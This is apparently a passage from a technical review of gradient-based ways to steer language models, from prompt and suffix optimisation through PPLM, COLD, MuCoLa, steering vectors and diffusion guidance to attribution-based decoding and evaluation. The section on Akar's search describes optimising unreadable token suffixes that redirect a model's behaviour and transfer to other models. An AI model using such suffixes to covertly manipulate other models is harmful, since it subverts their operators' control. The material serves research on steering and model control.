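The result, which the paper calls a gradient over reasoning, covers only part of the reasoning's role because the backward pass keeps the reasoning tokens fixed. It leaves out the influence the prompt has by changing the reasoning, which may be the main reason to change the prompt. Step 5 could recover some of this influence by generating new reasoning for each candidate, but the printed algorithm doesn't specify whether it does.

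Das and colleagues compared GReaTer with methods in which a language model reads the mistakes and suggests a better prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on school maths problems (GSM8K), varied reasoning tasks (BBH) and logic problems (FOLIO).

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: GSM8K | BBH | FOLIO | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K | BBH | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" only | 88.6 | 71.7 | 65.0 | 79.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
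| Best of four word-based methods | 88.6 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 81.1 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| GReaTer | 89.4 | 76.6 | 69.1 | 82.6 | 68.7 | 62.6 |

The gains over the best alternative are largest on BBH, at 3.7 and 5.6 points, and range from 0 to 1.6 points elsewhere. The word-based methods were at a disadvantage in this comparison because the same small models had to write the suggestions.

### Matching the hidden states of a German answer

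For the German task, Akar replaces the target text with target hidden states. These states come from a steering vector, which is added to the model's hidden states to push the output towards a chosen behaviour.

1. Run the model on pairs of texts, one a German question and answer and the other its English counterpart. Subtract the English hidden state near the end of the text from the German one, and average the differences. Do this at four layers.
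2. Run the model on an English question, adding twice this vector to the hidden states at the template tokens between the user's message and the response. Record the resulting hidden states t.
3. Remove the vector. Search for 20 tokens to put at the end of the message so that the hidden states a at the same template tokens come close to t.

The search minimises the sum of the squared distances ‖a − t‖² over the four layers and the template positions. The template tokens are the same for every question and come before the response, so the score doesn't depend on any particular German wording. As before, the search uses gradients to shortlist swaps and forward passes to test them. It tests 512 swaps at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 altered prompts for one question.

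Akar ran it on 30 English questions and counted the German answers with language-detection software.

| Target of the search | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed German opening | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| Hidden states from the steering vector | 86.7% | 96.7% |

On Gemma, adding the steering vector directly gave 90.0%, so the text reproduced nearly all of the vector's effect. Hidden states were a much better target than the German opening on Gemma, at 26 answers to 11. On Qwen the difference was 29 to 25, which could be chance. The comparison also somewhat favours hidden states, because Akar chose the vector's strength by trying several values on the same 30 questions but tried only one German opening. Even so, the opening is a fragile target, since it worked on Qwen and mostly failed on Gemma.

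Akar also tested the correspondence in the other direction by measuring how the 30 suffixes changed Gemma's hidden states and averaging the changes. When Akar added twice this average as a steering vector, with no suffix, Gemma answered 80% of the questions in German.

A suffix found for one question has little practical use, so Akar searched for a single suffix that worked for 20 questions at once, then tried it on new questions and other models.

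| Model used for the search | The same 20 questions | 30 new questions | Other models, on the 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90% | 73% | Gemma-1.1-2B 65%, Gemma-2-9B 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95% | 80% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 95%, Qwen3-4B 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 97% | Llama-3.2-1B 95% |

In this experiment, the suffixes carried over better to models of similar or smaller size than to larger ones. Making the text readable helped a lot. When GPT-5.5 rewrote Gemma's suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, the resulting suffix worked on 97% of the new questions, and on all of them with Gemma-2-9B. When the rewrite came at the end, with no further search, the suffix worked on only 70% of the new questions with Gemma-2-2B.

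The most likely explanation for the better transfer is that the rewritten suffix contained something close to an ordinary request for German, which any capable model would follow. Akar found that starting the search from the plain instruction "Please answer in German" made almost no difference to the final results, but doesn't report how well that instruction works unaltered, so the comparison is missing. The plain instruction would surely be the sensible first attempt for choosing a language. The experiment is more useful as evidence about targets, and it covers one easily detected behaviour, 30 questions and mostly a single random seed.

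### Feedback in words

Most current tools for improving prompts don't compute gradients, although some borrow the name. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), Pryzant, Iter and colleagues have a language model criticise a prompt based on a batch of examples, then edit the prompt to address the criticism, which they call a "gradient". *TextGrad* (2024) extends the approach, for example by having GPT-4o write feedback on the instructions given to the weaker GPT-3.5.

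A written criticism can suggest rewriting a whole paragraph rather than swapping a single token. But it doesn't provide a number like the dot product g · e′, which predicts how much each possible edit would change the score. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that methods using such criticism often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy doesn't accurately explain how they behave.

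Recent results for these methods are strong. *GEPA* (2025) has a model reflect in words on its own attempts at a task, including its reasoning and tool use, and combines lessons from the prompts that did best. It reports beating MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimiser, by over 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths competition. It also reports a higher final score than Group Relative Policy Optimization, which changes the model's weights, reached after 24,000 training attempts. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) divides a prompt into fixed sections and improves each with its own feedback, partly because repeated rewriting tends to make prompts longer and harder to manage. It beat both TextGrad and the unimproved prompt on two sets of exam-style questions, with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answering. These comparisons don't include token gradients, so they don't show how feedback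 in words would perform against them.

The choice between feedback in words and gradients often depends on access to the model. Feedback in words requires only the access needed to send prompts and read replies, and it produces prompts that people can read and correct. However, the model must be good enough to diagnose the mistakes. Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, in *Revisiting OPRO*, found that Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B had limited success at improving prompts this way. Gradients require the weights, but they provide information that a small model may be unable to put into words. In conference slides on GReaTer, Das and colleagues (2025) suggest combining the two. A language model could propose whole phrases and a gradient could rank them, but the final choice would still depend on the forward pass.

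## Taking gradient steps while the text is being generated

A prompt search computes all its gradients before the model writes the final response. Other methods compute new gradients during generation, so each correction can depend on the text written so far.

### Plug and Play Language Models

In 2019, models such as GPT-2 could continue a text but couldn't reliably follow an instruction about its topic or tone. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 with a much smaller attribute model, which estimates the probability p(a | x) that a text x has an attribute a, such as being about science. The simplest attribute model is a list of words on the topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives those words as the next token. For sentiment, they trained a single-layer classifier that takes GPT-2's hidden states as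 input.

While a language model writes, it stores key and value vectors for every earlier position, and its next prediction depends on the earlier text only through them. The method, PPLM, shifts these stored vectors, H, before each new token:

1. Run the model forward and compute log p(a | H + ΔH), where the shift ΔH starts at zero.
2. Backpropagate to the stored vectors and update the shift: ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ
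3. Repeat the first two steps 3 to 10 times.
4. Run the model with the shifted vectors to get a new distribution p̃ for the next token.
5. Mix p̃ with the original distribution p, and sample the token from the mixture.

Here α is the step size. With γ = 0, step 2 is ordinary gradient ascent, and with γ = 1, every update has the same length however small the gradient is.

Without a constraint, these updates soon produce unnatural text that scores well only under the attribute model. PPLM therefore adds a penalty to the update for the KL divergence between p̃ and p. The mixture in step 5 is a second safeguard, proportional to p̃^0.9 × p^0.1 or the same product with similar exponents. Suppose the updates raise two tokens to a probability of 0.2, one from 0.02 and the other from 0.000001. Before rescaling, the mixture gives them 0.16 and 0.06, so it reduces the token that GPT-2 originally found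 less likely by far more.

Human judges rated the results for topic, sentiment and fluency, with fluency on a scale of 1 to 5. In the rows marked "best of several", the attribute model selected one of the samples.

| Method | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
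| PPLM, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

When steering toward a topic, most of the gain came from the gradient. When steering toward a sentiment, one steered sample was no better than the best of several unsteered samples, and it was much less fluent. GPT-2 often writes a negative passage by chance but seldom writes one on a given topic, so choosing among samples helps more with sentiment.

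Shifting the stored vectors also affects words outside the list. In one science passage, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". A simpler method, which directly raises the probabilities of the listed words, kept 35.7% of passages on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM.

Dathathri and colleagues also reversed the gradient of a toxicity classifier. On prompts designed to provoke racist text, the share of toxic responses fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell for two and rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

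With ten updates, each token takes about 11 forward and 10 backward passes instead of one forward pass. A 100-token passage takes about 1,000 backward passes, and each extra sample of that length takes about 1,000 more.

### Moving a whole draft

PPLM's gradient accounts for only about one token ahead, and the method can't change earlier words. This is a problem when a story needs a sentence between "Arnold was scared of cats" and "Arnold dumped his girlfriend". Ordinary left-to-right generation gave "He was afraid of the dark." COLD, a method that adjusts every position of the draft at once, gave "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover."

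Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, represent the draft by a full set of vocabulary logits at each position, so that every position holds a blend of tokens. They define an energy E, which is lower for better drafts. For the story, it combines how probable the language model finds the draft, how well the draft predicts the ending, and how many of the ending's keywords it contains. Each step moves the whole draft ỹ:

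ỹ ← ỹ − η∇E(ỹ) + ε

Here η is the step size and ε is random noise. Without the noise, the draft would settle in the nearest local minimum of E. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. With suitable noise and shrinking steps, it samples drafts with probability proportional to exp(−E). COLD takes 2,000 steps and gradually reduces the noise.

On 200 stories, human judges gave COLD's sentences 2.96 out of 5 for overall coherence, compared with 2.70 for ordinary generation and 2.87 for an older gradient method. COLD drew 16 samples per story and picked one partly by how well it fitted the ending. Ordinary generation never used the ending, so this selection may account for some of the difference between the two.

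*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which stores one embedding per position instead of a logit for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and embeddings of 2,000 numbers, a 20-token draft has 40,000 numbers instead of a million. On the graphics cards used in the tests, MuCoLa handled drafts of up to 500 tokens, while a version with vocabulary-sized vectors ran out of memory beyond 20.

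MuCoLa also replaces COLD's fixed weights with limits, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. If f is the measured value and c the limit, the constraint's weight λ changes at each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(f − c))

The weight grows while the draft breaks the limit and shrinks towards 0 once the draft complies. After that, only the language model's probabilities and the noise move the draft.

Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoLa on 10,000 prompts, generating 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. The chance that at least one of a prompt's continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 8.8%, compared with 11.8% for DExperts, which uses two extra language models to adjust the next-token probabilities. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 25.5 to 29.9 with MuCoLa and to 38.2 with DExperts.

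### Turning the draft back into tokens

Suppose a draft gives "New" a slightly higher logit than "Los" at the first position, and "Angeles" a slightly higher logit than "York" at the second. Taking the top token at each position gives "New Angeles". COLD avoids this by choosing tokens from left to right. At each position, it considers only the language model's k most probable tokens given the words already chosen, and picks the one with the highest logit in the draft. After "New", those k tokens should include "York" but not "Angeles".

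The shortlist can also exclude a token that a constraint requires. When Qin and colleagues raised k from 2 to 100, the grammar rating fell from 4.38 to 3.80 out of 5. The rating for fit with the ending rose from 2.88 to 3.09 at k = 10, then fell to 3.03 at k = 100. Overall coherence hardly changed.

MuCoLa moves every vector to the nearest token embedding after each step. Without this projection, most of the low-energy drafts were garbled. However, the projection undoes any step too short to reach another token. PEZ avoids this problem by storing its unprojected vectors. In MuCoLa, the added noise can move a vector far enough to reach another token.

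Both methods were tested on writing a sentence that contains four or five given words. NeuroLogic, a beam search designed for this task, uses no gradients.

| Method | Average number of given words included | Perplexity | Human fluency rating (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 3.30 | 28.6 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 4.24 | 55.0 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 4.49 | 23.5 | 2.29 |

The gradient methods included more of the given words, but people preferred NeuroLogic's sentences. For example, given "hand", "sink", "soap" and "wash", COLD wrote "The sink soap is a hand wash soap made from natural ingredients." The ratings for COLD and NeuroLogic match those in the earlier COLD paper, so different people probably rated MuCoLa, which makes its lead over COLD in fluency uncertain.

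Both methods need a fixed draft length. COLD took 33.6 seconds per sample with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on a task with 20-token drafts, and MuCoLa takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation. Many of MuCoLa's 50-token outputs ended in repetition. Constraints can also conflict. When Kumar and colleagues used MuCoLa to generate a positive passage containing a typically negative word, or the reverse, it failed about 90% of the time.

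### One vector for one sentence

Gradient descent can also adjust a single vector inside the model until the model writes a chosen sentence. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did this with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and searched for the vector z that maximises the sentence's log-probability under teacher forcing. They then gave GPT-2 only z and a start token, and generated text by greedy decoding. The table shows BLEU, a measure of word overlap that is 100 for an exact match.

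| Where they added the vector | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 34.0 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward block | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Just before the logits | 6.7 | – |

The failure in the last row occurs because z is added to the final hidden state, which the matrix W turns into logits. This adds the same Wz to the logits at every step, so it favours the same words throughout and can't specify their order. A vector added in the middle layers passes through more attention layers, so its effect can differ from one position to the next.

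Subramani and colleagues hypothesized that the model already encodes the information needed to produce the sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a retrospective by the first author, describes an earlier experiment that complicates this. With LSTMs, an older type of language model, fitted vectors reproduced random strings of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. The model can't have learned those strings, so the vectors must have supplied the information. Real sentences were easier to reproduce than random strings of the same length, which suggests that what the model had learned about language also helped.

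Subramani considers the results evidence that a frozen model can serve as a general-purpose text generator, and suggests they could have encouraged later work on prompting. In the retrospective, Subramani also concedes that reproducing text exactly in the LSTM work did not guarantee that the vectors would be useful for anything else.

### From a sentence to a behaviour

A vector that makes GPT-2 write one particular restaurant review doesn't make it write positive reviews in general. To isolate sentiment, Subramani and colleagues fitted a vector to each of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews. They then averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other. If the review-specific parts of the vectors vary independently, averaging 100 vectors shrinks those parts about tenfold and keeps the part that all the vectors share.

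They then took the vector that reproduces "the desserts were very bland" and added 1.5 times the difference, and GPT-2 wrote "the desserts were very tasty." In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became "bitter" repeated over and over at a strength of 1.5, and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

Each test sentence first needed its own fitted vector, so this experiment edits known sentences and doesn't show that the difference vector would make GPT-2's responses to new prompts more positive. Subramani's retrospective distinguishes "exact" from "concept-based" steering and credits the 2022 work with the first demonstration of concept steering during generation. That is true only in a narrow sense, because PPLM had already steered topic and sentiment in 2019.

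To steer a behaviour, later researchers mostly replaced the fitted vectors with differences between the model's own hidden states, as in Akar's vector for German answers. Computing these differences takes only forward passes. Researchers also measure success by how often the behaviour appears across many prompts, rather than by whether the model reproduces one string.

### Gradient guidance in diffusion models

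Recent work on gradients during generation often uses masked diffusion models. These predict every masked position in each round, so a draft of the whole response is always available for scoring. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the classic form of guidance, in which an external classifier's gradient nudges each round towards a target. A common alternative trains the model with and without a condition, then guides generation by combining the two predictions instead of using a gradient.

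Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, use the gradient of a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to rate responses. Their method, EntRGi, repeats four steps:

1. Run the diffusion model to get a token distribution q for each masked position.
2. Build an embedding for each of these positions from q, and run the reward model on the draft.
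3. Backpropagate the reward to the embeddings. If g is the gradient at a position, each vocabulary token gets the value g · e′, the same dot product that HotFlip uses. Raise the logits of tokens with above-average values and lower the others.
4. Fill in the positions where the diffusion model is most certain, and leave the rest masked.

In step 2, averaging the token embeddings gives the reward model an unfamiliar blend, while using a sampled token makes the gradient inexact, so EntRGi mixes the two:

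embedding = (1 − w) × average embedding + w × sampled token's embedding

The weight w is the entropy of q divided by its maximum, log K, for a vocabulary of K tokens. The idea is to use the average when the model is confident, because the average is then close to a real token.

This weight, w, stays small even at fairly uncertain positions. If a position is evenly split between two tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000, w is 0.69/10.8, or about 0.06, and the reward model receives a blend of about 53% of one token and 47% of the other. For w to reach one half, the position would have to be evenly split among about 224 tokens. The formula therefore helps mainly where predictions are very spread out, as they often are in early rounds. Tejaswi and colleagues report that EntRGi beat APS, an earlier method that always uses the sampled token, on diffusion models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

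Guidance like this takes a lot of computation, because each newly filled position changes both the diffusion model's predictions and the reward gradient. In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) found that several tokens could share one reward gradient with little loss of quality if the diffusion model updated its predictions after each token. Their method was up to 4.4 times faster than guiding one token at a time, with similar reward scores. However, text could also earn such scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

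Updating the predictions matters because guidance makes tokens chosen together more likely to clash, as in "New Angeles". Thaker and colleagues counted a clash when filling in one token cut the other's probability to less than about 37% of its previous value. Guidance raised the average number of clashes from 1.04 to 2.47, and the share of prompts with at least one from 58% to 90%. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) identifies a related weakness in older guidance methods, which keep the calculation manageable by assuming that tokens change independently.

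Some methods for guiding diffusion models change the predicted logits without backpropagating through the model. In *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a DNA model amplified changes in some directions 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as in others, which made gradients through it unstable. Correcting the logits directly gave higher rewards. They tested the method on DNA, proteins and molecules, so its benefit for text is less certain.

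### Why people often compute the vector in advance

With a steering vector computed in advance, generation needs no backward pass, classifier or reward model. Adding a 2,000-entry vector at four layers takes 8,000 additions per token, while a forward pass through a model with a billion parameters takes roughly two billion operations. Developers can also test the same vector on many prompts before using it. A gradient computed during generation makes a different change to each text, so a step size that works on one prompt may garble the response to another.

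The drawback of a fixed vector is that it pushes in the same direction whatever the model has written, so it can't steer the text toward a particular ending. Unlike MuCoLa's constraint weights, it also doesn't weaken once the text meets the requirement. None of these experiments compares fixed vectors with gradients computed during generation on the same task, so the case for fixed vectors rests more on lower compute and convenience than on better control. Gradients can still help to build the vector, as in GrAInS, which uses attribution scores to choose the tokens that go into it.

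## Using attribution scores to decide where to steer

Most steering vectors come from the difference between a model's hidden states on wanted and unwanted text. That difference includes everything that distinguishes the two groups, including length and wording. Attribution scores can narrow it down by identifying the prompt tokens that push the model towards one response or the other.

### Building a vector from influential tokens

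Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *GrAInS*, start with prompts that each have a preferred and a dispreferred response. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, these are a factual answer and a misleading one. The method has seven steps:

1. For each prompt, take the contrastive score of the preferred response, with the dispreferred one as the foil.
2. Compute an Integrated Gradients score for each prompt token.
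3. Select the k tokens with the highest positive scores and the k tokens with the most negative scores.
4. Replace the positive tokens with the baseline embedding and run the model again. At each layer, subtract the new hidden state at the last position from the original one. The result, δ⁺, is what the positive tokens contributed to that hidden state. Do the same for the negative tokens to get δ⁻.
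5. At each layer, find the first principal component of the δ⁺ vectors, which is the direction in which they vary most across the prompts. Call it v⁺, and get v⁻ from the δ⁻ vectors in the same way.
6. Subtract one from the other: v = v⁺ − v⁻.
7. While the model writes, add λv to the hidden state at every position and layer, where λ sets the strength. Then rescale each hidden state to its original length.

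Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and λv is (3, 0). Adding them gives (6, 4), which has length 7.2. Rescaling the sum to length 5 gives (4.2, 2.8), so the hidden state has turned towards v without getting longer.

The method needs gradients only to build the vector. Building it from 50 TruthfulQA examples took about 96 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card, and adding it slowed generation by less than 4%.

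Step 5 needs care because a principal component has no natural sign. Both v⁺ and −v⁺ lie along the same line, and the wrong sign on either component would turn the subtraction in step 6 into an addition. The paper's formulas don't specify the sign, but one sensible rule is to make each component point the same way as the average of its δ vectors.

Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the average first, so it can miss what the prompts have in common. If four prompts gave δ⁺ vectors of (1, 2), (1, −2), (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average would be (1, 0), but the first component would be (0, 1). In practice, though, the component did better than the average. Steering with the component raised Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA accuracy from 51.4% to 59.9%, while steering with the average raised it to 56.2%.

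### How much the attribution adds

The main experiment on Llama-3.1-8B used 50 examples, three tokens in each group and five integration steps. TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 34.15% to 47.37%. These figures come from the preprint, *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), and the abstract of the published version gives the same gain of 13.22 points. Five steps is very few for Integrated Gradients, so the scores may be far from summing to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline, but GrAInS uses only their ranking.

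To test how much the choice of tokens matters, Nguyen and colleagues changed only how they picked them. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. Toxigen tests how a model handles toxic text, and FaithEval tests whether it sticks to a supplied passage that contains misleading or contradictory information. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Choice of tokens | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval |
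|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 48.10 | 68.00 |
| Random | 38.47 | 52.66 | 67.29 |
| Plain gradients | 41.68 | 55.28 | 69.12 |
| SmoothGrad | 45.06 | 58.32 | 71.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.37 | 60.94 | 70.94 |

On TruthfulQA, steering at tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients raised the score by 13.2 points. Steering at randomly chosen tokens raised it by 4.3, about a third as much. Random selection uses no information about which answer is better, so that third of the gain probably comes from something else, possibly the steering strength λ, which the researchers tuned on held-out questions with known answers.

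Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a simpler method that averages the difference between hidden states on preferred and dispreferred examples, without using attribution. It reached 44.62%, which is better than GrAInS with plain gradients and about level with SmoothGrad. So masking tokens improves on CAA only if the attribution is good enough.

The ranking of the gradient methods is less certain than it appears in the table. The test used about 690 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so each figure has a standard error of nearly two points. Chance could explain Integrated Gradients' 2.3-point lead over SmoothGrad, though not its larger lead over random tokens. The formulas for plain gradients and SmoothGrad also leave out the multiplication by the embedding. Without it, adding up the gradient's entries gives the effect of raising every entry of the embedding by the same amount, which has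 no obvious meaning for a word. Gradient-times-input, which includes the multiplication and takes one backward pass, would have been a fairer comparison for Integrated Gradients.

The Toxigen gain is also uncertain because the unsteered model scores 48.10% in this comparison but 51.19% in the paper's main results. The GrAInS score is nearly the same in both (60.94% and 60.98%), so the gain is 12.8 points in this comparison and 9.8 in the main results.

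### What else the vector changes

A vector that improves truthfulness is of little use if it makes the model much worse at other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. In-context vectors (ICV) is another steering method that builds its vector from hidden states without attribution.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69.27 | 74.58 |
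| GrAInS | 69.15 | 74.29 |
| GrAInS without rescaling | – | 70.65 |
| ICV | 69.18 | 74.41 |
| CAA | 51.49 | 62.91 |

Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by 0.12 points with GrAInS and by 17.78 with CAA. Nguyen and colleagues credit the selective use of attribution for the difference, but ICV preserved accuracy equally well without it. Rescaling clearly helps, since Qwen lost 3.6 points without it, but this doesn't explain most of CAA's loss on Qwen.

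The strength of each vector may partly explain these results. The researchers tuned every method on the behaviour they wanted to improve, and a strength chosen that way can be far too high for other tasks. Plotting TruthfulQA against MMLU at several strengths would show whether a weaker CAA vector could keep most of its TruthfulQA gain with a smaller loss on MMLU.

When GrAInS fails, it usually steers too weakly to change the response. It uses the same steering strength, λ, for every prompt, although some prompts need a higher value.

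### Rebalancing the image and the text

Attribution can also set the strength of a correction separately for each token. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, CVPR 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes name objects that aren't in the picture because the words they have already written make those objects likely.

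An image enters the model as a series of vectors, much like token embeddings. At each step, GACD (Gradient-based Influence-Aware Constrained Decoding) takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to each input vector and adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It then sums these totals separately over the image, the prompt and the earlier output to measure the influence of each.

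If the text has more influence than the image, GACD runs the model a second time without the image and combines the two sets of logits:

new logits = (1 + α) × logits with the image − α × logits without it

GACD raises the scores of tokens that the image makes more likely, and uses the gradients to set the strength of this adjustment, α. Suppose the image has an influence of 3 and the prompt, the more influential of the two text groups, has 5. In the run without the image, the prompt has 6. GACD treats influences as if they combine the way logits do, so the image's new influence is 3(1 + α) and the prompt's is 5(1 + α) − 6α. Both equal 4.5 when α = 0.5.

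Suppose "beer" has a logit of 2.0 with the image and 2.2 without it, while "bottle" has 1.8 and 1.0. The original model would write "beer". With α = 0.5, the new logits are 1.9 for "beer" and 2.2 for "bottle", so the model writes "bottle".

When the next word is a noun, GACD changes the second run by keeping the image vector that most influenced each noun already in the response. The subtraction then weakens guesses based on objects the model has already named, such as guessing "table" because it has named a chair. In a test on 200 pictures that contained a chair or a table but not both, one model wrongly named the other object 23.5% of the time. In 31.9% of those errors, the same image vector had the most influence on both words.

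GACD's balance is only approximate, because the sizes of gradients don't subtract the way logits do. If the prompt's gradients in the two runs point in different directions, its new influence can be well above 4.5. A group's total influence also grows with the number of vectors in it. As a response gets longer, the earlier output gains influence partly because there is more of it, so a fall in the image's share doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the image.

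GACD reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained an invented object from 36.4% to 24.3% on one set of images. But GACD also ends a response early when the image's share of the influence drops below a threshold, and this accounts for much of the improvement. For a different set of images, the next table gives the percentage of captions with an invented object as Wang and colleagues added each part of the method.

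| Model | Original | Image strengthened | Noun rule added | Early stopping added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 41.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 57.8 | 53.6 | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 45.0 |

Between half and two thirds of each reduction came from stopping early. A shorter caption gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes, but it also leaves more out. On LLaVA-1.5, early stopping cut the average caption length from 95.5 to 85.0 and the share of real objects mentioned from 79.4% to 77.3%.

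Plain gradients were good enough for GACD. With them, mPLUG-Owl2 answered 84.2% of yes-or-no questions about objects correctly, compared with 83.4% using a version of Integrated Gradients that took about 50 times as long. But GrAInS did much better with Integrated Gradients, probably because it depends on picking three tokens correctly, while GACD needs only the totals for large groups, in which errors on single tokens can average out. Even with plain gradients, GACD doubles the running time.

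### Choosing the token that depends on the instruction

GrAInS and GACD change the model's hidden states or logits. *Attribution-Guided Decoding* (Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution to choose among the tokens that the model already considers likely, without changing its hidden states or logits.

1. Mark a region of interest in the prompt, such as the instruction "Your response must include the keyword 'royal'".
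2. At each step, take the five most probable next tokens and drop any with a probability below 5%.
3. For each remaining candidate, run AttnLRP backwards from its logit and add up the scores of the tokens in the region.
4. Write the candidate with the highest total.

In a description of Edinburgh, "festival" may be the most probable next word, but "royal" depends more on the instruction, so the method chooses it. The raw logit is usually a poor target, but it works here because the method compares the candidates with one another. If the instruction raises all their logits equally, every candidate's total rises by the same amount and the choice stays the same.

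Negative scores are essential for enforcing prohibitions. When an instruction forbids the word "night", its mention in the prompt tends to get a negative score for the candidate "night", so the method avoids it. Attribution methods that discard the sign, such as Grad-ELLM and HETA, couldn't do this.

Guiding every token can damage the writing, so a second version applies the rule only when the entropy of the next-token distribution is high, on about a fifth of tokens. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a riddle that had to contain "afternoon" and "distressed" and no commas. Ordinary decoding left out "distressed". Guidance at every step included both words but produced a long run-on sentence. Guidance at only the high-entropy steps produced a proper riddle with both words.

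The table gives results for the same model on a test with 25 types of instruction. Another language model judged the quality of the responses. Context-aware decoding, a rival method, contrasts the logits computed with and without the instruction, much as GACD does with the image.

| Method | All instructions followed | Quality | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 66.0% | 81.3% | 53.7% |
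| AttnLRP at every step | 79.1% | 73.2% | 57.9% |
| AttnLRP at uncertain steps | 74.5% | 76.4% | 56.9% |
| Gradient-times-input at every step | 70.8% | 81.8% | 57.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 73.9% | 72.6% | 53.7% |

AttnLRP made the model follow more instructions, but gradient-times-input reached the same product of instruction-following and quality scores with no loss of quality. The quality scores cover only responses that followed all their instructions, so each row's score comes from a different set of responses. The gains also vary by model. Gemma 3 4B followed 84.7% of the prompts without steering, 86.0% with AttnLRP at every step, and 80.6% with gradient-times-input.

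The region can also be a source document. On HotpotQA, the share of correct answers that Llama included in its response rose from 52.4% to 59.8% when the method favoured tokens that depended on the supplied text.

The method's main limitation is that it can only choose from tokens the model proposes. If "royal" had a probability of 4%, it would never reach step 3. Each token can also take up to five backward passes.

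### Judging a steered model by what it writes

Researchers often measure steering by checking whether the model gives a preferred response a higher probability than a dispreferred one. This is quick, but the score can improve while the generated text stays the same, as with the fixed German opening. For example, if steering raises the preferred response's log-probability from −42 to −39 while the other stays at −40, the model now ranks the pair correctly, but both responses are still far too unlikely to be generated.

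GrAInS provides a direct comparison. On SPA-VL, a set of safety-related questions about images, Nguyen and colleagues measured likelihood and checked whether the text LLaVA-1.6-7B generated was closer in wording to the preferred response. ICT is a steering method that relies on a separate object detector.

| Method | Preferred response more probable | Generated text closer to the preferred response |
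|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.24% | 42.38% |
| CAA | 43.71% | 42.13% |
| ICT | 43.18% | 47.65% |
| GrAInS | 48.35% | 46.79% |

CAA gained 3.5 points when scored by likelihood but gained nothing when scored on generated text. ICT did slightly worse than CAA on likelihood but had the best score of all on generated text. Likelihood scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing between steering methods when the goal is to change the text people read.

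The second column is also only a rough guide, because it counts shared words and sequences of words. For example, "Yes, it is safe" and "No, it is not safe" share most of their words but mean opposite things. The measure also gives little information about fluency, because garbled text can still be closer to one response than to the other.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models followed unrelated instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A response that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0. The researchers chose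 the strength of each vector using half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

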